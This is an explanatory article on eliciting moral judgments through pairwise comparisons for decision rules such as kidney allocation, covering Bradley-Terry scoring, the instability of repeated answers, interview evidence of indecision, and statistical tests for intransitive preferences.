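# Inconsistent and undecided pairwise choices: eliciting conflicting moral principles for automated decision rules

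## What is assumed when a decision rule is learned from pairwise choices?

A decision rule is a fixed procedure that gives an output for every case. Examples include the algorithm that matches donors with patients in a kidney exchange and the procedure a charity uses to choose a recipient for each incoming load of food. Such rules contain moral judgments, such as whether a younger patient comes before an older one. In kidney exchanges, a committee has usually made these judgments using ad hoc weights, according to *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020).

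Researchers in participatory design (involving the people a system affects in its design) and AI alignment (making AI systems act as people want) have tried to get such judgments from a wider public. They usually use pairwise comparisons, which ask which of two options is better. A person answers dozens of these questions, a researcher fits a statistical model to the answers, and the model then decides new cases. This is straightforward when the person has a single clear standard, but many people have several, such as fairness between groups and help for the worst-off, and these point to different options in hard cases. The person may then change answers from one day to the next, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or find no answer at all, but the model still ranks every option.

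Four uses of pairwise choices recur in the literature. For autonomous vehicles, the Moral Machine web experiment asks people which of two groups a self-driving car should spare, and *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) turns the answers from 137 countries into one set of weights per country over 24 moral features. In kidney allocation, people choose which of two patients should receive the only available organ. For food donations, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the staff, donors, volunteers and recipients of a Pittsburgh charity which of two organisations should get a delivery, as part of their WeBuildAI framework. For language models, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the model on the pooled choices. Although the stakes differ greatly, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analysed human preferences from all four domains with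 the same model of choice in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*.

### From two patients to a rule

Freedman and colleagues published every step of the kidney study, so it is a good example to follow from start to finish. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor trade donors. Sometimes two sets of trades would save the same number of patients, and the exchange needs a way to break the tie.

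The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, which patient attributes an allocation policy should and should not consider. Age was the attribute people most often said it should consider, with 80 mentions, though age was also the example in the instructions. The researchers then turned the three most popular categories into attributes with two values each: age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one alcoholic drink a month or five a day), and other health problems (none major, or skin cancer in remission). These combine to give eight possible patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people chose who should get the single kidney in each of the 28 pairs.

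Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call a question like this local because both options are outputs for a single case. The question was also a forced choice, because participants could only pick one patient or the other.

Next comes the fit. A score model gives each option one number and predicts choices from the difference between the numbers plus noise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace back to a paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If option *i* has the positive score $p_i$ and option *j* the score $p_j$, the probability that a respondent chooses *i* is

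$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

In terms of logarithms, with $s_i = \ln p_i$, the same probability is $1/(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)})$, so that only the difference between the two log scores matters. (A close relative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, uses the normal curve in place of this logistic one. Lee and colleagues chose it for the food charity, and Hamilton and colleagues note that in practice the two usually give very similar fits.)

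Freedman and colleagues set the score of the most popular patient, who was young and healthy and hardly drank, at 1. A 30-year-old heavy drinker without other health problems scored 0.103, and a 70-year-old who hardly drank, also without other health problems, scored 0.070. The model therefore predicts that the 30-year-old is chosen over the 70-year-old with probability 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 0.60.

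The last step turns the scores into a rule. The matching algorithm still maximizes the number of transplants, as before, but when several solutions reach that maximum, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. If a tie comes down to the two patients just described, the younger one gets the kidney every time, even though the model predicts that four in ten choices would favor the other patient. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that any rule of this type always saves the patient with the higher-scoring profile.

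Freedman and colleagues simulated a kidney exchange with and without scores learned from respondents' pairwise choices. Without the scores, the exchange matched about 62 per cent of patients whatever their profile. With them, it matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. The order of the scores mattered, but their exact values made little difference. A pair on which respondents split 60 to 40 therefore has much the same effect on who gets a kidney as a pair on which they split 99 to 1. If the smaller majority is an accident of how people cope with a hard question, it still shapes policy. The researchers offered the study as a proof of concept and wanted doctors, policy-makers and patients involved before anyone used such scores.

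The figure of 0.60 is also ambiguous, because the fit pooled all 289 respondents. Six people in ten might always favour the younger patient, or everybody might do so usually but not always, and the scores would be the same. One remedy is to fit a separate model to each person and combine the models afterwards. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, describes the process in this order, with data collection followed by learning and then aggregation. Aggregation, the combining of many people's rankings into one, has a large theory of its own. But conflicts between principles arise earlier, within a single person, so Flanigan and Si restrict their analysis to a rule for one individual.

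A further assumption is that the rule also holds for pairs participants were not asked about. This matters little in the kidney study, where the 28 pairs covered every comparison among the eight profiles. With more attributes, there are too many pairs to ask about, so designers usually make the score a weighted sum of attributes and estimate the weights. Lee and colleagues asked each participant 40 to 50 random questions about organisations that differed in factors such as travel time and poverty rate. The fitted weights then ranked all possible recipients for any new donation, although the participant had never made most of the comparisons in that ranking.

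### What a score does to a preference

A preference is complete if, for any two options, it ranks one as better or both as equally good. It is transitive if A is at least as good as C whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C. The ordering of numbers has both properties. Representing a person's preference by one number per option therefore assumes, before any answers are examined, that the preference is complete and transitive.

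The two properties enter at different points, though. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, define one option as at least as good as another if respondents choose it with a probability of at least one half. With only two possible answers, the two probabilities for a pair add up to one, so at least one reaches a half and the pair has a ranking. Completeness follows from the forced choice alone, without any score. Someone who cannot decide between two patients still has to choose one, and that choice is recorded as a preference.

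The score adds a strong form of transitivity. If respondents choose *a* over *b* at least half the time and *b* over *c* at least half the time, then under Bradley-Terry they must choose *a* over *c* at least as often as they make either of those choices. More exactly, the odds of choosing *a* over *c* must equal the product of the other two odds. Freedman and colleagues illustrate their method with three imaginary patients, where 63 of 100 people choose *a* over *b* and 58 of 100 choose *b* over *c*. The odds are 1.70 and 1.38, and their product is 2.35, so about 70 of 100 people should choose *a* over *c*. In the illustration 72 do, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that, in general, an exact Bradley-Terry score exists if and only if the logarithms of the odds sum to zero around every closed loop of options.

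If 60 of 100 people choose *a* over *b*, 60 choose *b* over *c*, and 60 choose *c* over *a*, the log odds around the loop add up to about 1.2 instead of zero. Each patient has won 100 of 200 comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts an even split on every pair. Respondents who tossed coins would have produced the same scores. In less symmetrical data the fit does yield a ranking, but Okahara and colleagues explain that the standard estimation method then pulls the scores towards the best transitive approximation, which mixes whatever real order exists with the effects of the loop. The software gives no warning of this, so a researcher has to go back to the raw choices to see it.

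Flanigan and Si prove that a score model can represent a person with any number of principles if two conditions hold. The principles must be separable, meaning that each one's verdict on a case does not depend on how the rule decides other cases. The person must also always reach a decision, however evenly the reasons balance. The weighted sum of the principles then behaves exactly like a single score. So the substantive assumption is that a person can always add up competing reasons, one case at a time.

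### Three principles and three rules

A principle here is a standard that a person treats as authoritative and uses to rank decision rules. (Flanigan and Si call this a "priority".) Three of their examples matter most below. Proportionality is the principle that each group should receive its target share of the benefit, so two districts with equal need should each get half of the food. Egalitarianism is the principle that the recipient who gets least should get as much as possible, regardless of group. Equal treatment is the principle that cases differing only in a protected characteristic should be decided alike, so two pantries with the same need, size and distance should be treated the same even if the people they serve have different religions.

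An invented example shows how the three can favour different rules. A food charity is considering rules A, B and C for dividing deliveries between two districts, each with a target share of one half. Rule A splits the food evenly, B splits it 60 to 40, and C splits it 70 to 30. The squared differences between each district's actual and target share add up to 0.00 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.08 for C. The recipient who does worst gets one delivery a month under A, four under B and two under C. When the charity checks pairs of matched cases, A treats both cases alike in 90 per cent of pairs, B in 70 per cent and C in all of them.

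These measures have different units, so they need a common scale before they can be added. The simplest scale gives the best of the three rules a 1 on each principle, the worst a 0, and the third a score based on where it falls between them. Suppose a member of the charity's board then weights proportionality at 0.40, egalitarianism at 0.35 and equal treatment at 0.25.

| Principle and measure | Weight | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
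|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionality: squared distance from target shares (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.00 → 1 | 0.02 → 0.75 | 0.08 → 0 |
| Egalitarianism: monthly deliveries to the worst-off recipient | 0.35 | 1 → 0 | 4 → 1 | 2 → 0.33 |
| Equal treatment: matched cases decided alike | 0.25 | 90% → 0.67 | 70% → 0 | 100% → 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Rule B wins. If the board member compared the rules two at a time using these totals, she would choose B over A, A over C and B over C, and a score model would fit her choices perfectly. But this example compares whole rules, while in the usual survey she would only choose which of two pantries should get today's bread.

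The weights also commit her to trade-offs she may not notice. On this scale, one extra monthly delivery to the worst-off recipient is worth 0.117, the same as 14 percentage points of equal treatment. She may have no view on whether that rate is right. The weights also have meaning only relative to the scale. If the charity drops C, which came last, and rescales the two remaining rules, A beats B by 0.65 to 0.35 with the weights unchanged. Anyone who asks people for weights has to fix the scale and tell them what it is.

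Four things can disturb the procedure, and they can look much alike in recorded choices. The first is noise. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated controversial kidney allocation questions over two weeks and found that people departed from their own more frequent answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. The second is cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) suggests that these can arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. The third is indecision, which may be indifference, where no principle gives a strong reason for either option, or conflict, where strong reasons on both sides leave the person undecided. The fourth is principles about the whole rule. For example, an egalitarian choosing which pantry gets today's bread would first need to know which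 of them went without last week.

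## How often do people change or withhold their answers?

Boerstler and colleagues checked whether people give the same answer when asked the same question again. Two groups of online participants chose between imaginary kidney patients in up to ten sessions of 60 questions each, over two weeks. Most pairs of patients were random, but six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their attributes changed to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers meant three of the six to be easy and three to divide opinion.

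In the first study, the patients differed in the decades of life they stood to gain, their number of children, their drinking and their criminal record. Thirty people signed up, and 19 answered at least 300 of the 600 questions, the minimum for inclusion. In the second study, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. This study kept 52 of 82 recruits. Each repeated pair appeared twice per session, so anyone who finished had answered each of these pairs 20 times.

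Stability here means the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who picks the same patient 16 times out of 20 is 80 per cent stable. The lowest possible score is 50 per cent, but someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59 per cent on average, because one side usually comes up more often.

People hardly ever changed their answers on the easy pairs. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years and had two elderly dependants, and the second would gain five years and had none. People chose the first patient in 99 per cent of answers, and stability was also 99 per cent. On the three hard pairs in the second study, stability fell to between 86 and 88 per cent. In one of these, one patient was underweight, with ten years to gain, one dependant and five years on the waiting list, and the other was obese, with 20 years to gain,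 no dependants and three years on the list. Answers to this pair split 53 to 47.

On the four pairs that divided participants, instability ranged from 10 to 14 per cent, narrower than the 10 to 18 per cent in the paper's abstract. Two of the supposedly hard pairs in the first study turned out not to be controversial. These figures understate how often two answers disagree. If a participant chooses the same patient 86 per cent of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, any two of their answers will differ about 24 per cent of the time. Researchers who ask only once can't tell whether they got the participant's usual answer.

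Stability also varied widely between people. On the hard pairs, it ranged from 50 to 100 per cent, and only 5 of the 52 participants in the second study never changed an answer to any repeated pair. Accidental clicks explain little of this instability, because participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

People also change their answers to moral questions that aren't about kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite a study of sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save more (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2023). From 8 to 20 per cent of its participants switched between "should" and "should not".

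### Close calls and slow answers

The evidence is against carelessness as an explanation for the changed answers. When the researchers dropped all answers that took less than nine seconds, average stability in the second study fell from 93.1 to 92.1 per cent. On the three hard pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. The gap was largest on the pair that split 53 to 47, where unusual answers took 13.7 seconds and usual ones 9.1. The number of attributes that differed didn't explain much either. One of the easy pairs differed on all five attributes, as the three hard ones did, and people were still 99 per cent stable on it.

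On the hard pairs, people's answers were more stable when the choice was less close for them. The researchers measured closeness by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each participant, with a weight for each attribute, and calculating the gap between the two patients' scores. The rank correlation between this gap and stability was 0.54. This result is partly circular because the model was also fitted to the repeated questions, which made up a fifth of each session. Someone who keeps switching on a pair will tend to get weights that give the two patients similar scores.

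Because six pairs are a small sample, Boerstler and colleagues also compared whole sessions. They trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session and used the models to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs. The researchers also simulated a perfectly consistent person, who always applied the same rules in the same order (in the second study, longer wait first, then more dependants, then more life gained, and so on). Models trained on separate sessions of this person's answers agreed on only 88 to 89 per cent of pairs. If that is a fair benchmark, more than half of the apparent inconsistency comes from fitting a model to 60 answers.

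Models of two different people agreed on 73 to 75 per cent of pairs, so participants seemed to agree with themselves only about six percentage points more than with strangers. The authors call this small gap surprising, but the real gap is probably wider. To compare different people, they trained each model on all of a person's sessions. To compare a person with herself, they trained each model on only one session, and a model trained on less data is more erratic.

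### Noise or a change of view?

A person who answers the same question differently on Monday and Friday may have made a mistake on one of those days or changed their mind in between. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to distinguish these two explanations with a larger sample. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three sessions. All five sessions were completed by 132 people. Sessions were about two days apart and again had 60 pairs each, now with eight attributes per patient.

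Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of them, one attribute favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In another two, two attributes favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four attributes favoured each patient. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20 per cent and was lower on the seven-to-one pairs. Participants saw each repeated pair between six and ten times, so choosing at random would have produced instability of about 34 to 38 per cent. The highest observed average was more than half that level.

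People changed their answers more on pairs that were close calls for them. This time the researchers estimated closeness only from questions they didn't repeat, which removes the circularity. But this kind of fit gives an erratic respondent small weights, so every pair looks like a close call for her unless the researcher rescales the weights, as Boerstler and colleagues did. People who spread their attention over more attributes also changed their answers more, and people who took longer changed theirs modestly more. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are more than random noise, because they correlate with features of how a person decides.

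The link between changed answers and close calls only weakly supports this conclusion. A score model predicts the same link for a person whose scores are fixed but whose choices include some random noise.

Comparing a person's answers over time is a better way to distinguish independent slips from a gradual change of view. Slips should cause about the same amount of disagreement however far apart the sessions are, while a gradual change should cause more disagreement as the gap grows. The researchers trained a model on each person's answers from each session and measured how much that person's models agreed, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, so views seem to drift only slightly on average.

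The average may hide differences between groups of people, so the researchers split the sample at the median twice, once by how stable a person's repeated answers were and once by how stable the fitted models were across sessions.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Use of the attributes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied on few attributes from the start, then on fewer |
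| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Relied on more attributes at first, then on fewer |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Relied on many attributes throughout |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Relied on many attributes throughout, with large shifts in their importance |

(A median split always puts about half the sample in the less stable group, so the table is no guide to how common instability is.)

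The people in the first two rows narrowed their attention as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case a designer should follow their later answers, or they may have grown tired and stopped reading everything, in which case the earlier answers are the better guide. The choices look the same in both cases. For the last row, the researchers report a strong correlation (0.74) between shifts in importance and session number, but they measured the shifts as a running total, which can only go up. This group differs from the others in the size of its shifts. Mostly random answers would also produce large shifts, a possibility Keswani and colleagues mention, noting that this group answered faster than the one in the row above.

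Participants whose answers were less stable were also harder to predict. The researchers trained a separate neural-network version of the Bradley-Terry model on 80 per cent of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. When they instead fine-tuned a single language model, GPT-2, on all participants' answers, the difference was 5 points, but GPT-2 did worse than the individual models for every group.

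Some of that extra error would remain with any model. If a person gives her less usual answer one time in five, a model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong one time in five. A more informative test was how error changed over time. The researchers trained a model on a single session and tested it on later ones, ten questions at a time. In the least stable group, error rose with distance from the training session for three of the four sessions they could use, and the result for the fourth narrowly missed significance. Constant noise would not produce such a rise, but a real change of view or growing fatigue would. The researchers say that a person's choices alone are rarely enough to tell which of the two happened.

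### Twenty people explain their choices

To find out why people answer as they do, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public online. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was drawing up rules for kidney allocation. They named the attributes they thought relevant, then talked through their choices between three pairs of patients. The first pair presented a conflict between two attributes the participant had just named. The interviewers took the other two pairs from the study by Boerstler and colleagues because many people had changed their answers to them.

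Almost everyone brought up age, usually because a younger patient has more life ahead. Many wanted to count dependants, though some thought this unfair to people without children. Participants disagreed about drinking, obesity and criminal records, and most rejected working hours. Almost all ruled out race, gender and religion without prompting.

People who agreed that an attribute mattered often had different reasons. Some saw time on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, others as time spent suffering, and others as a place in a queue. These reasons lead people to treat the same waiting time differently. The interviewers had mentioned that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and some participants counted waiting time only once it reached that range. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Half of the 20 participants used thresholds like these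 or other non-linear rules, which a weighted sum of attributes cannot represent without extra terms.

Participants decided quickly when all the attributes they cared about favoured the same patient. Otherwise, they simplified the choice. Many dropped an attribute if the difference was small. One participant set aside a two-year difference in waiting time and decided by life expectancy. Some added up points for each patient, and others let a single attribute decide. Participants also reasoned differently about the pair that had split answers 53 to 47 in the repeated survey. One chose the patient with 20 years to gain, saying it was "in a spot of indecisiveness". Another thought the pros and cons cancelled out and went by the waiting list, which favoured the other patient. A third also chose the other patient, imagining a child who would be a young adult in ten years, and added, "I wouldn't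 sleep well after making this decision."

The description gave only a number of dependants, so the child was imagined. Four participants wanted more information before they could judge firmly. Keswani and colleagues point out that people who fill such gaps differently on different days may give different answers without any change in their values.

According to the interviewers, 4 of the 20 participants changed an opinion they had stated earlier, and 6 expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence. One participant said that working hours shouldn't matter, but began to treat them as a sign of quality of life when choosing between a pair. Many said that weighting the attributes came closest to what they were doing, but when asked for the weights, they could only say which attributes counted for more. One participant liked the idea of leaving the calculation to a computer because it would spare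 them the guilt.

Flanigan and Si later obtained the transcripts and coded them for signs of indecision, partly by hand and partly with a language model. They looked for back-and-forth reasoning, statements that the choice was difficult, hedging, self-correction and discomfort with choosing. Of the 20 participants, 18 showed at least one of these signs, and 8 showed signs on at least two of the three pairs.

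Those two figures also give a rate per question. Ten people must have shown signs of indecision on exactly one pair, and eight on two or three, for a total of 26 to 34 of the 60 decisions, or roughly half. This is a high rate, but all the pairs were chosen to be hard. They either set a participant's own criteria against each other or had made earlier respondents waver. An ordinary survey with random pairs would contain many easier questions.

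The criteria were also broad. Someone who thinks aloud will go back and forth and correct herself even on the way to a firm conclusion, and "I think I'd say patient A" may just be politeness. These broad criteria probably explain much of the gap between 18 of 20 and the interviewers' own 6 of 20. The language model's part in the coding is another reason for caution, and percentages based on 20 people are rough. The transcripts do show that people can describe their difficulty when given the chance, but they are poor evidence of how many people in a larger population would be unable to decide.

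Researchers can also ask people directly whether they feel conflicted. Flanigan and Si cite experiments by Rosas and colleagues (2019) with sacrificial dilemmas, in which many participants reported feeling conflict while making each judgment. Direct reports have an advantage over repeated answers and transcripts because they separate the feeling of conflict from the choice. A person can feel torn every time and still always choose the same option. The result may not carry over to kidney allocation, though. In a sacrificial dilemma, people decide whether to act or let things happen, while in an allocation question they decide which of two people to help. Boerstler and colleagues cite brain research suggesting that people process the two differently.

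The repeated kidney surveys did not measure how often people would rather give no answer, because every question required a choice. Participants often abstained when McElfresh and colleagues (2021) gave them that option in similar comparisons.

### Several explanations for one changed answer

A changed answer involves one pair, while a cycle involves at least three pairs. A person's answers can form a cycle and still be stable, for example if she gives the same answers every day for two weeks. Someone with a firm ranking who occasionally makes a mistake will change her answers even though her views contain no cycle.

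Slips alone can produce a cycle. Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C, but departs from this ranking on a random 14 per cent of questions. If she answers each of the three pairs once, she produces a cycle if she slips only on A against C, which has a probability of 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 0.10. She also produces one if she slips on both of the other pairs but not on that one, which adds 0.14 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 0.02. Her answers will therefore form a cycle about 12 per cent of the time, even though her ranking did not change. Separating real cycles from these requires a test of transitivity, and neither of the repeated kidney surveys included one. Boerstler and colleagues' own model assumes acyclic preferences, and they mention this assumption as something for later work to examine.

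Inferring a conflict of principles from a changed answer is just as uncertain. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, a person who is indifferent between two patients may choose one today and the other tomorrow while following the same policy. Slow answers don't rule this out, since a close call can take time even for someone who weighs everything on a single scale. A person with a real conflict may also answer consistently. The participant who fell back on years of life when undecided might do so every time, and would then appear to have a clear view.

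Someone may also change her answer on purpose. If two patients have almost equal claims, she may think that each should have a fair chance, and so favour one on one day and the other the next. Her answers would look like noise, although they follow a principle about how the rule should treat the two over time. None of these studies asked about this.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to real decisions. The participants were lay people with nothing at stake, and in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues the median answer to a repeated question took six seconds. A doctor on an allocation committee would know more about the patients and could discuss them with colleagues, which might make her answers more consistent. Her decisions would also have real consequences, which could just as easily make her hesitate more. In the larger survey, two thirds of those who passed the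 attention checks did not complete three sessions, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. Both surveys also ended within about two weeks, while an allocation rule may stay in force for years, long enough for people to change their minds for reasons other than noise.

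## Are moral choices really intransitive, or only noisy?

The simplest way to look for cycles is to ask a person about every pair in a set of options and count the cycles in the answers. Three options make three pairs, and with two possible answers to each pair there are eight sets of answers. Six of them agree with a ranking, as the list in *Measurements of Rationality* shows. The other two are cycles, in which the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. Statisticians call a cycle of three options a circular triad.

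Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistency in 1940. Suppose a member of an allocation committee compares five patients in all ten pairs. Patient A wins four comparisons, B and C win two each, and D and E win one each. Five patients make ten groups of three, and in every group that is not circular, exactly one patient beats the other two. A patient with $w$ wins does this in $w(w-1)/2$ groups. Subtracting these from the total leaves the number of circular triads:

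$$d = \binom{5}{3} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2} = 10 - (6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2.$$

For an odd number of options $n$, the maximum number of circular triads a person can produce is $(n^3 - n)/24$, which is 5 when $n$ is 5. The coefficient is 1 minus the person's number of circular triads divided by this maximum, so here it is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. It is 1 when the answers fit a ranking and 0 when they are as circular as possible.

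A coefficient of 0.6 is hardly better than chance. If someone tossed a coin for every answer, each group of three would have a one in four chance of forming a loop. Over ten groups, that makes 2.5 circular triads on average, which gives a coefficient of 0.5. Of the 1,024 possible sets of ten answers, 480 contain two circular triads or fewer, so someone tossing a coin would do at least as well as this committee member 47 per cent of the time.

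Both of her circular triads could also come from a single slip. Suppose she chose A over all the others, B over C and D, C over D and E, D over E, and E over B. Both triads, B–C–E and B–D–E, include the choice of E over B. Reversing that one answer removes them and gives the ranking A, B, C, D, E.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an extreme example of this, in which a person choosing between pairs of 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, prefers the higher number in every pair but one. Her answers contain one cycle if the exception is that she prefers 0 to 2, but 100 cycles if she instead prefers 0 to 101. In both cases, changing one answer would make her choices fit a perfect ranking, so the number of cycles mostly reflects how far apart the two options in that answer are.

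Other indices have similar problems. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, object to a numerical index of intransitivity because it is not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the same participants using two conditions on choice probabilities, which are now the usual tests.

### Two conditions on repeated answers

Both conditions concern the probability $P(A,B)$ that a person chooses A over B, which a researcher can estimate only by asking the same question many times. Weak stochastic transitivity requires the person's majority answers to form a ranking, so if $P(A,B)$ and $P(B,C)$ are both at least one half, $P(A,C)$ must be too. The Bradley-Terry model includes this requirement and adds further ones.

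The triangle inequality allows for a person whose ranking changes. In any ranking of three options, at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" can be true. A person who always answers from some ranking, though not always the same one, must therefore satisfy

$$P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) \le 2.$$

The same limit applies to the reverse loop and to every other group of three. Regenwetter and colleagues explain that, for forced choices among up to five options, these inequalities are also sufficient, meaning that if all of them hold, some mixture of rankings could have produced the data.

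Suppose a committee member chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60 per cent of the time. Her majority answers form a loop, so weak stochastic transitivity fails. But the three probabilities add up to 1.8, which is under the limit of 2. She could produce these figures by using the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often for 80 per cent of her answers, and their three reversals equally often for the rest. She would then choose A over B with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, and the other two pairs work the same way. She might have a clear ranking each time, but base it mainly on age on Monday, dependants on Wednesday and waiting time on Friday.

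Regenwetter and colleagues give a more everyday example. An academic teaches in three buildings, each next to a different meeting place, and always meets her student at whichever available place is nearest to where she taught that day. Over a term she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. The student suspects her of being irrational, although distances cannot form a cycle. He envies a colleague whose adviser picks the alumni center over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70 per cent. That adviser's majority choices form a consistent ranking, but the probabilities around the loop sum to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, and no mixture of rankings can produce a sum above 2.

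Neither condition implies the other, so a researcher who reports a violation has to specify which one failed. Passing the triangle inequality also does not prove that a person's preferences are transitive. A person who firmly holds the cyclic view but slips on 40 per cent of questions would give the same three figures of 60 per cent as the committee member above. A person who answers by tossing coins passes too, with a sum of 1.5. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the data they examined, but they prefer the simpler account.

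### Ignoring small differences

Tversky (1969) made the best-known claim to have found real cycles, in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He started with a rule that many people would find sensible. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise, so when two candidates' scores differ by three points or less, she hires the more experienced one.

The same rule can produce a cycle among kidney patients. Suppose someone picks the patient who has waited longer, unless the waiting times differ by two years or less, in which case she picks the one who would gain more years of life. Patient A has waited one year and would gain 20 years, B has waited three and would gain 15, and C has waited five and would gain 10. She picks A over B and B over C because the waiting times in each pair differ by only two years. But A's and C's waiting times differ by four years, so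 she picks C over A. She has followed the rule each time, without making a mistake or changing her mind. One participant in the kidney interviews did something similar, setting aside a two-year difference in waiting time.

Tversky built five gambles to elicit this. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the chances only as sectors of a disc, which made neighbouring chances hard to tell apart, but they saw the prizes as numbers. He expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by prize and between distant ones by chance of winning.

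Tversky tried this on 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose first answers fitted the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each compared every pair 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they would not remember their answers. Six violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five by Tversky's test. One student chose the bigger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the likelier win in 85 per cent of choices between the two most extreme gambles. Afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

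A second experiment is closer to the allocation of scarce goods, because the options were people. Thirty-six students chose between college applicants who had percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 students whose answers again suggested the rule of ignoring small differences. He estimated how large a gap in ability each of them ignored, then created applicants with gaps above and below that threshold. About 31 per cent of the groups of three applicants were circular. The best-fitting model with weak stochastic transitivity predicted 20 per cent, and the rule predicted 30. The instructions may have encouraged the rule, since students were told that ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. When Tversky showed one student his own cycles, the student first blamed a mistake, but after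 hearing the rule explained he called it a reasonable way to choose.

Tversky also proved a more general result about a person who compares two options attribute by attribute, turns each difference into an advantage for one side and adds up the advantages. With three or more attributes, her choices are sure to be transitive only if every advantage is proportional to the difference. If she gives small differences less than their proportional weight, some possible options form a cycle, although a given survey may not include them. Tversky thought people were more likely to compare options this way when they see them one attribute at a time. A survey that lists two patients side by side, with a row for each attribute, could have this effect.

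### The reanalysis

Regenwetter and colleagues dispute how much Tversky's first experiment shows, partly on statistical grounds. Tversky compared his results with a standard chi-square distribution, which is wrong for hypotheses made up of inequalities. Iverson and Falmagne redid the analysis in 1985 and found only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

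They also object that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong standard, since a person whose rankings change can violate it. When they applied the triangle inequalities to the same eight students, six exceeded a limit, but only one did so significantly, and another was borderline. The student described above chose the first gamble over the third 70 per cent of the time, the third over the fifth 60 per cent of the time, and the fifth over the first 85 per cent of the time. These proportions add up to 2.15, and the limit is 2. With 20 answers per pair, an excess of this size can easily arise by chance, and the test of all his answers together gave a p-value of 0.34.

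Tversky selected his participants for signs of intransitivity, so a single significant result among 18 volunteers could be a false alarm. He had defended the selection in advance because he wanted to know whether reliable cycles were possible at all, however rare they might be. The defence is sound for that question, but a survey designer cannot use the results from his eight students to estimate how common cycles are.

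Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students, without screening them. Each student compared all ten pairs 20 times in each of three sets of gambles. One set updated Tversky's prizes, one had equal expected values to make the choices harder, and one offered prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Only one student violated the triangle inequalities significantly, on both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did on the non-cash set.

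This experiment also shows that we can learn little from a count of cycles. Over 20 rounds, each set gave 200 groups of three to check, and choosing by coin toss would produce 50 cycles on average. The student who failed the test produced 29 in one set and 46 in the other, while other students produced as many as 55 and passed. Some of those who passed may have had a different ranking each time, and others may have had no preference at all.

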